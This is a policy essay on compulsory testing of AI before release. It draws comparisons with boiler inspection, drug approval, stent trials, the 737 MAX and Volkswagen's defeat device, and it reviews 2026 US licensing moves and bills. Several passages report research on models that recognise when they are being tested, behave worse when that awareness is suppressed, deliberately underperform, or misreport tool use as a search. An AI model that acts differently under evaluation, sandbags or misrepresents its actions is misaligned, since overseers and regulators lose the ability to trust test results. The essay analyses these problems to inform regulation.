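The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that, across all 20 categories, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. The simulation did better than that assumption mainly where behaviour had changed a lot, which is where a warning is most useful.

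OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Regulators would also struggle to copy it, because they don't have the company's conversations. But the method lost only a modest amount of accuracy when the company repeated the exercise with 100,000 public conversations, with the average error rising from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) see public data as a way for governments and independent researchers to run realistic tests.

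### Volkswagen's defeat device

All these estimates are wrong if a product behaves differently during the test than in normal use, as Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to do. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million American vehicles.

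More trials would not have helped, because the official test accurately measured what the cars did in the laboratory. Measuring emissions on the road led to the discovery. In 2014 an analysis by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation cast doubt on how clean the cars were in ordinary use. The EPA and California's regulator then uncovered the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. When the EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015, the allegations covered seven model years. The agency soon told carmakers that it would add tests designed to find such devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported.

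One response is to hide the test. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest writing a new test for every product, using each test only once, or calculating the score with cryptography that hides the test from the developer and the model from the tester. With cryptography, the developer learns only whether its model passed, and a little randomness near the pass mark stops it from working out the questions. The tester can then use a set of *n* test cases on roughly *n*² models before having to replace it.

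Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from preparing the answers, but it doesn't stop a product from detecting that it is being tested. Detection was enough for Volkswagen, whose software turned a car's emissions controls fully on only during tests.

### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model may recognise a test even if nobody designed it to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers compared model families from three companies, and the newest model in each family scored highest. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, and they may not consider the question unprompted.

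In some settings, models seldom mention on their own that they might be being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an extremely low rate, but cautions that models may notice a test without writing it down.

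The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites a finding by Anthropic that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some test scenarios when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. If that finding is right, the model's ordinary test results made it look safer than it was. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research that found effects differing in size and direction between models, while another study found at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models. A model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences, as Li and colleagues note, and a regulator could then block a model that would have been safe in use.

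Even uncertainty about whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test can make the test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all the material from traditional tests. This is good evidence that the model could not distinguish the simulation from ordinary use, although OpenAI has tried this method only on its own models.

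### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the version tested, but developers keep changing their systems. If each monthly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious defect, the chance of at least one within a year is 22%.

Giving an AI system new tools can make an old error more harmful. When an AI scribe only drafts notes, a doctor can correct a wrong drug name before anyone acts on it. If the vendor later connects the scribe to the pharmacy's ordering system, the same error may become a prescription. A hospital can also create a new risk without changing the software, for instance if it uses a scribe in a children's ward that was tested on consultations with adults.

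Testers can anticipate some of these changes. To test a coding agent, OpenAI had a second AI model imitate the responses the agent would get from files and programs. When the second model had access to the original files and to records of earlier responses, an automated judge could barely tell its imitations from real responses. But the company acknowledges that past conversations may be a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model or a new product.

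### Failures that tests find easily

Tests remain very useful for finding frequent defects. A thousand trials will almost certainly reveal an error that occurs once in 100 uses, and the developer can repeat them to check that a repair worked. Testers can also prepare cases for hazards they already know, such as confusion between two drugs with similar names. For known risks that are rare but severe, OpenAI considers such targeted tests better than its simulation.

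Tests are also well suited to finding dangerous capabilities, because a single success proves that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a well-defended server once in 1,000 attempts, the regulator knows it has the ability, and an attacker can make 1,000 attempts. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. The testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Li and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the ways that recognising a test can distort the result.

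Tests are poor at finding failures that nobody has imagined, or harm that builds up over months as people come to rely on a system. A regulator can reasonably require tests for the hazards it can name, but a pass should not count as evidence about other hazards.

### Passing bad systems and blocking good ones

A test can pass an unsafe system or fail a safe one. Chance alone produces both errors, because a model that fails on one sample of cases may pass on another, as Singh and colleagues point out. Stricter rules make the first error less likely but the second more likely. Suppose the law requires three million trials without a failure. A system that fails once in a million uses then has only a 5% chance of passing, but a system ten times safer has a 26% chance of being blocked.

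Longer tests can reduce both errors, but they may become impractical. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles. During the testing, people would keep dying in crashes that the safer cars could have prevented.

The consequences also depend on what share of systems are unsafe. Suppose a test blocks 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe, it blocks 80 unsafe systems and 90 safe ones, so more than half of the blocked systems are safe. Of the 830 that pass, 20 are unsafe. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of unsafe systems. Its last column shows how much harm an unsafe system must do for the test to break even, as a multiple of the benefit lost when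 the test blocks a safe one, excluding the cost of the test itself.

| Unsafe systems before the test | Blocked systems that are safe | Approved systems that are unsafe | Harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 0.2% | 12.4 times the benefit |
| 10% | 53% | 2.4% | 1.1 times the benefit |
| 50% | 11% | 18% | 0.13 times the benefit |

The same test can be worthwhile for one kind of product and wasteful for another. A regulator also cannot judge a test only by the share of blocked systems that turn out to be safe. That share rises if the law leads careless developers to improve their systems or stay out of the market, because fewer of the systems tested are then unsafe.

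Repeated attempts weaken the test further. An unsafe system with a 20% chance of passing has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A regulator that allows retests therefore needs to see every result, including the failures, and judge them together.

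## Evidence from boilers, medicines, medical devices and aircraft

Imperfect tests can still prevent harm, and governments have required them since the nineteenth century. The records of four industries help show what compulsory testing or inspection added to the effects of competition and reputation.

### Steamboat boilers

In the 1820s and 1830s, steamboats carried passengers and freight on the Mississippi and its tributaries, and their boilers sometimes exploded. Passengers could not see weak iron or a low water level. Engineers understood little more than passengers did, and a popular theory held that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers disproved the hydrogen theory and blew up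 test boilers in a quarry.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the danger on the western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860. The table shows averages of their yearly rates per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew.

| Years | Federal law | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None in force for most of the period | 34 | 286 |
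| 1839–52 | Weak inspection law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–60 | Strict inspection law | 2 | 28 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer well before any effective regulation. Langlois and colleagues suggest this was because boilermakers and mechanics made many small improvements, and because boats came to have fewer owners, who each had more to gain from training and supervising the crew. Fear of losing customers may also have helped, but an owner whose boiler exploded could lose the boat as well, so the improvement is not clear evidence for reputation. Traffic grew so fast that annual deaths from explosions still rose from 18 in 1825–29 to about 180 in 1848–52.

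Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and several other states followed. These laws applied only to travel within each state and had almost no effect, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

The first federal law, in 1838, required two inspections a year but did not say what inspectors should check. Owners paid $5 for each inspection, and inspectors had no other income from the job. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, like the pollution audits in Gujarat. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

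The 1838 law also made liability stricter. Any explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence, and captains could face manslaughter charges. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York held that prosecutors did not have to show wilful misconduct by the captain. But many owners had too little money to be worth suing, and victims brought few cases. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of this law on explosions.

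The U.S. Congress passed a much stricter law in August 1852. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test boilers every year with water at one and a half times their working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. A passenger steamboat that did not comply could not get its papers, so the law was a form of approval regulation. But at the owners' request, Congress dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

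The estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply that the law cut explosions per mile by about 65% and deaths by about 83%, after allowing for the existing trend, crowding and the age of the fleet. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the law had started in 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared.

Congress passed the law after a series of disasters, so some improvement might have followed without it. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, reports more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law, but the figures from Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 on the western rivers in all of 1852. Their figures also show slightly fewer explosions per mile that year than the average since 1839, so a return to normal after a bad year cannot explain the fall.

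Better equipment is a more serious rival explanation. Shortly before 1852, many boats acquired clearer water gauges and pumps that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was stopped. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents also published 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings, which had previously appeared in only 500 copies. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have saved more lives than the regulations. If so, the government helped more by producing new knowledge than by forcing owners to reveal what they knew.

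The inspectors were fallible too. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of a controversial safety device that the Treasury introduced under the new law. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. The crew had grossly overloaded the boat after a hurried boiler repair, and an annual inspection could not prevent either of these.

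The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, a private firm founded in 1866, insured factory boilers and sent inspectors to examine them. Unlike the fee-paid inspectors of 1838, an insurer loses money if a boiler it passed explodes. Suppose a boiler has a 1-in-200 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would cost the insurer $10,000. A $15 inspection that halves that chance is worth making, because it saves the insurer $25 a year on average.

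The insurer has less reason to prevent losses its policy does not cover. If each explosion also does $30,000 of uninsured harm to workers, the inspection prevents an expected $100 of harm in total. At $60, the inspection is worthwhile for society but not for the insurer. Insured factories may have had safer boilers partly because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance, so a low accident rate among them would not prove that inspections worked.

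### Medicines before and after 1962

Harm from a medicine is harder to recognise than a boiler explosion, because a patient who gets worse after taking it may blame the disease. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The risk to its reputation had not led Massengill to run the test that would have revealed the danger.

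Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, sales could begin.

This law kept thalidomide off the American market. In other countries, thousands of women who took the sedative during pregnancy had children with severe deformities. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked its sale in the United States because the manufacturer had not tested it adequately. But companies could still hand out unapproved drugs for research, with almost no supervision. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten deformed babies were born to women among them. Seidman credits luck and Kelsey's unusual dedication with preventing a larger disaster.

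In 1962 Congress closed this loophole by giving the FDA control over tests on people. It also required evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and stopped drugs from being approved automatically after 60 days. The paperwork one company submitted grew from 27 pages for a drug in 1938 to about 72,000 for another in 1968.

Reputation did not make drug manufacturers candid. Seidman observes that they generally made bolder claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America, where the market was freer, than in the United States, where the FDA set standards for promotional material. Doctors could not easily correct the manufacturers, because a doctor learns little about a drug from her own patients unless she runs a large controlled experiment.

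### Whether the 1962 law did more harm than good

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law had made patients worse off. The number of new chemical entities (drugs based on compounds not previously marketed) fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman used the growth in demand for medicines to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

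He then looked for evidence that doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962. If they had, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they discovered that it did not work. Demand four years after a drug's introduction was about the same as at the start, so Peltzman concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated the benefit of avoiding ineffective drugs at about $100 million a year. He estimated the losses at $300–400 million from the loss of new drugs and information and $50 million from weaker competition, which made the net loss $250–350 million a year.

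Peltzman's test for waste assumes that doctors find out whether a drug works. If they don't, demand for a useless drug can stay high indefinitely. Senator Gaylord Nelson made a similar objection when he questioned Peltzman at a 1973 hearing, arguing that experts, rather than sales, should determine a drug's value. Peltzman did have some expert ratings, from hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law. But when the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged about three in ten ineffective. The review covered many combinations and variants as well as new compounds, which may explain some of the difference.

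In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out another weakness in Peltzman's estimate of the lost drugs. He attributed to the law all of the decline in new drugs that growth in demand could not explain. But companies may have run out of easy discoveries, or better science may have led them to run more safety tests. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, in which case reputation would account for part of the decline.

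Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. Companies in Britain faced the same scientific difficulties, and thalidomide had harmed children there too, but British law did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Further analysis suggested that American regulation had raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. This probably understates the effect of regulation, because Britain had also tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies had to meet American requirements to sell in the United States.

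The law therefore slowed innovation, though by less than Peltzman claimed. It may also have favoured large companies. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms as rules tightened. But we cannot tell from a higher cost per drug whether patients were worse off, because the extra tests also produced information.

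The FDA's use of its veto added to the delay. It approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had the power to block them. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the agency in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals but had never investigated a failure to approve a drug. Officials can expect public blame for approving a harmful drug, but patients rarely know when they have missed out on a good one.

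From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees in return for faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years of life lost. Philipson and Sun put the benefit of faster review at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

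The figure for life-years saved converts economic gains into health rather than counting patients who survived. Even so, the gains far exceed the losses in both studies. The reform mainly reduced the time the FDA took to examine test results, so these findings do not show that companies should have done fewer tests. An AI regulator could likewise shorten delays by hiring enough examiners, without lowering its standards.

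### Measuring the best length of a trial

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the European and American stent markets between 2004 and 2013. In Europe, manufacturers had to show private certifiers, like the one that approved PIP's breast implants, that a stent was safe and performed as intended. In the United States, the FDA also required proof that it was effective, usually from a large randomised trial.

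| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale at a time, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Stents with a published trial before release | 20% | 86% |
| Typical number of patients in those trials | 280 | 1,313 |
| Typical total length of those trials | 19 months | 28 months |

European doctors had more stents to choose from than American doctors, but less evidence about them. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier on average, and four fifths of all stents sold in Europe were never sold in the United States.

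The American trials gave patients more information but delayed their access to stents, so a simple comparison of the American and European markets cannot show whether the trials were worth the wait. Grennan and Town separated the effect of information from the effect of delay by looking only at European hospitals. Only some of the stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the time. European doctors could use all of them immediately, so the trials gave them information without any delay.

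If doctors learned from the trials, their use of the tested stents should have become steadier as the results came in. It should also have grown, because doctors prefer a product they are sure about. Both happened with the stents in American trials, and neither with the others. The tested stents were better on average from the beginning, but doctors' use of the two groups varied about equally at first, so the trials probably caused the later difference.

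The researchers then estimated how much doctors valued certainty and simulated longer trials for every stent. Each extra month of trials delayed access by a month and cost the manufacturer $1.6 million. The best policy was 16 to 17 months of trials beyond the European requirement, which would have raised the total benefit to patients and manufacturers by 4% to 6%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Europe tested too little, even with free access to the American results. Without those results, the total benefit in Europe would have been 6.4% lower.

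By contrast, Grennan and Town found no sign that use alone made heart specialists less uncertain about these stents, even though the specialists were attentive and well informed and implanted them for years. Nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened afterwards, so a manufacturer's reputation for effectiveness could hardly depend on how its stents had performed in ordinary use.

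Manufacturers, like buyers, mostly did not know in advance how well their stents worked. They also had too little reason to find out, because the extra trials often cost them more than they stood to gain. The study therefore supports compulsory testing even where sellers have no information to hide.

These results show that the best amount of testing depends heavily on the product. The lower figure in each range assumes that manufacturers stay out of the market if a trial would cost more than they expect to earn, and the higher figure assumes that they all enter.

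| Assumption | Best extra trial time | Gain in total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
| Quality of new stents half as uncertain | 0–1 months | 0–0.1% |
| Quality of new stents twice as uncertain | 18–19 months | 10.2–13.1% |
| Trials a fifth as informative | 0–1 months | 0–0.1% |
| Trials five times as informative | 9–11 months | 12.6–14.5% |
| Trials five times as expensive | 0–17 months | 0–6.3% |

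The fourth row is particularly relevant to AI. If tests reveal little about how a system will behave in use, requiring more testing brings almost no benefit, however uncertain buyers are. A law that improved the tests could achieve more than one that made them longer.

Grennan and Town also considered replacing the extra trials with better records of how stents perform after release. If such records were as informative as a trial and cost nothing, no extra trials would be needed, and the total benefit would rise by up to 18%. Real records would probably be less informative, because doctors do not choose stents at random.

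Both markets required basic safety tests, so the study cannot show what would happen without any. It also leaves out the effect of regulation on early research, which was a large part of Peltzman's complaint. In a summary for LSE, the researchers said their results supported stricter European rules but advised caution in applying the results to other products.

### Relaxing the rules for familiar devices

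Long trials are less useful for a product whose faults are already well known. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined what happened when the FDA moved established types of medical device into a less strict category. Some devices, such as soft contact lenses, no longer needed the most demanding approval but still had to pass a lighter review. Patent filings and applications for these devices rose by 140% to 315% compared with similar devices. Serious injuries and malfunctions also rose, but the increase could have been due to chance. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* described the safety results for this group in an earlier version as mixed and somewhat noisy, so they do not rule out moderate harm.

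The FDA dropped most requirements for other, lower-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, and serious incidents declined. Rogers thinks liability helps to explain the decline. While the FDA reviewed these devices, manufacturers could use their compliance as a defence in court. When the review ended, they lost that defence, so an injury could cost them more.

Two further results fit this explanation. Safety improved mainly among large companies, which cannot easily escape a big claim through bankruptcy. It did not change detectably in a later round of deregulation, when companies had already lost the legal defence. So a government can sometimes replace testing with liability, at least for mature products whose makers can pay claims. Few AI systems are mature, but a simple tool that has worked the same way for years might qualify.

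### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners need approval before they can carry passengers, and America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157.

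The hidden failure in the Boeing 737 MAX was in flight-control software called MCAS, which could repeatedly push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly, but Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports the House's finding that Boeing had concealed the software's existence from them. Airlines could not have discovered the problem by inspecting the aircraft or flying it normally.

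The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), refers to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also criticised "conflicted representation", meaning that Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Business Jet Traveler lists faulty assumptions about pilots' response times and pressure to keep up production among the causes.

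Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But other official inquiries also found fault with the design. America's National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not properly considered how pilots would cope with several alarms at once. Indonesian investigators criticised the software's reliance on one sensor but also found mistakes by Lion Air's maintenance staff and crew.

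The crashes were expensive for Boeing. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and American airlines could not fly it again until the end of 2020. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, calls the MAX Boeing's best-selling jet, so the company had a lot of future business at stake.

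How much the threat of a loss deters a company depends on how likely the company thinks a disaster is. On the simplest account of reputation, Boeing had enough reason to be careful, because a crash is impossible to hide, public investigators usually find the cause, and the penalty was $18 billion. But if managers had put the chance of a fatal flaw at one in 10,000, the expected cost would have been only $1.8 million, which is little compared with the cost of delaying a new airliner. The managers who had to meet the deadline would also not have paid the $18 billion themselves.

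Compulsory approval could have corrected this optimism if the FAA had made its own judgement, but the agency relied heavily on company employees who were under the same pressure. The case shows that a legal requirement adds little if the maker supplies the assumptions, does much of the checking and can withhold important facts. It does not show that approval is useless in aviation, where fatal accidents have become very rare.

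### How closely AI resembles these cases

The four products differ in ways that affect how well testing and reputation work.

| Product | Frequency of failure | Tracing the cause | Speed of change | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Up to 17 explosions a year | The boat was obvious, the reason often was not | Slow | Passengers and crew |
| Medicines | From common lack of effect to rare side effects | Difficult without controlled studies | A compound stays the same | Patients, sometimes unborn children |
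| Coronary stents | Common enough for a trial to measure | Hospitals did not link results to particular stents | New models constantly | Patients |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes in five months, after more than a year in service | Public investigators found it | New variants of an old design | Passengers and crew |

An AI scribe that makes a mistake in one note out of 50 resembles a stent, because a trial of moderate size can measure the failure rate of either. But a stent-sized trial could not show that a severe error occurs less than once in 100,000 notes, because 1,313 notes without a severe error would rule out only rates above about 0.23%. For failures that rare, the Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison, although a popular AI system gets so much use that its rare errors may appear within a day. Boilers exploded often enough for researchers to compare explosions before and after a law.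 No such record exists for AI disasters, so regulators would find it much harder to tell whether a new rule had worked.

Everyday AI errors are about as hard to trace as the effects of a stent or a medicine. Blame can be as hard to assign as it was after a steamboat boiler explosion, which could be the fault of the boilermaker, the engineer or the owner. AI has an advantage over steamboats because developers can keep detailed logs, which could serve the same purpose as an aircraft's flight recorders, but only if independent investigators had the right to examine them.

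AI changes much faster than any of these products. A medicine remains the same compound after approval, and a boiler could go a year between inspections, but an AI developer may replace its model within a few months, so a 16-month trial would outlast many models. The average quality of new stents hardly improved between 2004 and 2013, so patients lost relatively little by waiting. When Grennan and Town assumed that no stents had been available before, which made each new one more valuable, the best extra trial time fell to seven or eight months. Rapid improvement in AI likewise favors shorter tests.

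The 737 is the closest match for a product that changes in steps. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth model derived from the 737, and the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate. An AI regulator would likewise be tempted to treat each update as a small change to something it had already approved. But aircraft makers take years to develop a new version, so their regulator has far more time to examine it than an AI regulator would.

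AI differs most from these products in the harm it can do to outsiders. Most victims in these cases were using the product or travelling on it, even if someone else had chosen it for them. Patients harmed by an AI scribe are in much the same position, but an AI agent can also harm people who have no part in its use, such as the owner of a database it breaks into. Reputation would be an even weaker check on that kind of harm than it was on Boeing, and a regulator would have to look for dangers that customers had no reason to report.

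## Compulsory testing of AI in practice

Several governments already test AI systems before release or require developers to do so. The schemes differ in who runs the tests, what counts as a pass, who can block a release and how much the public learns. Most are too new to have a record of results, though schemes for medical devices are the main exception.

### Licensing without a published standard

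On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security adds that to create one lawfully, the administration would have needed to rely on an existing statute or get a new law from Congress, and the order does not rely on an existing statute.

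Ten days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is the version of Mythos open to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as the best way to get wider access approved, but did not want it to become the long-term default.

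Participation is officially still voluntary, and the White House maintains that AI shouldn't be regulated, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An October article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the resulting system as licensing in practice. Think tanks with quite different politics agree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the order as involuntary preapproval from the start. Developers that saw Fable disappear are unlikely to treat the government's next request as optional.

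The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody outside the process knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials, who assured it that the model was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Fable came back with new safeguards that limit what it can do, but the public cannot tell whether these fixed the original problem. Cato opposes requiring regulatory approval for AI in general, but it considers the informal version worse in some ways than a formal one, because a regulator acting under a statute would have to publish its reasons and let companies challenge them.

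Discretion of this kind also invites abuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic had less to do with the model than with the company's dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude. This is only a suspicion, but without a published standard the government cannot easily disprove it. The article also notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

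The limited release of GPT-5.6 looks more defensible because it resembles the capped trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend in their revised model. But the administration also chose the participants, which the revised model does not require and which lets officials hand out favours.

### What buyers learn from a secret test

According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its framework for testing advanced models in early August but declined to make it public. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

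A secret test can protect bystanders. If the government blocks a model that breaks into servers, the owners of those servers are safer even if they never hear about it. Buyers gain much less. In the earlier example, a safe system is worth 100 and costs 80 to supply, an unsafe one is worth 40, and half of all systems are safe. Suppose a secret test removes four fifths of the unsafe systems and none of the safe ones. Out of 100 systems, 60 remain, of which 50 are safe, so the average system is now worth 90. Buyers who don't know what the test covers or how strict it is may still offer 70, the average value before the test. Sellers of safe systems then leave the market, as they would have without the test.

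A buyer also cannot tell a model that passed easily from one that barely passed. And a hospital cannot use a test for national security risks to learn how often an AI scribe writes down the wrong drug.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a bank would help the next attacker. But the government could withhold those details and still publish the standard and whether each model met it.

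### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace this improvised system with a statute. Hashim and colleagues compared three bills on 4 December, none of which has become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Representative Lori Trahan |
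| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Government's role in a release | Must approve each advanced model first | Sets safety standards and can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Sets no binding safety standards but can block dangerous models |

MONITOR is the closest to drug approval. Under a licensing law, a developer has to wait until the regulator is satisfied, so uncertainty about a model's safety delays its release, whereas the same uncertainty favours the developer under a law that allows release unless officials object. The difference matters a great deal for AI because regulators have few established measures of catastrophic risk.

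The first version of FRONTIER, from July, shows how the second kind of law could work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a present or impending danger that the model will help cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order.

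These rules would address much of Cato's complaint. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on the same grounds, which would presumably have ruled out the action against Fable. But the government would have to show that the danger is imminent, so a model that might help someone build a biological weapon in two years' time could be hard to stop.

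The July version also required the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether, with their safety measures in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If the verifier puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the loss is $15 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk of something that has never happened, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite verdicts. Binding government standards would at least hold every developer to the same rule, though they would not remove this uncertainty.

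Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a group of other organisations asked the Senate in September to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and to make independent audits compulsory.

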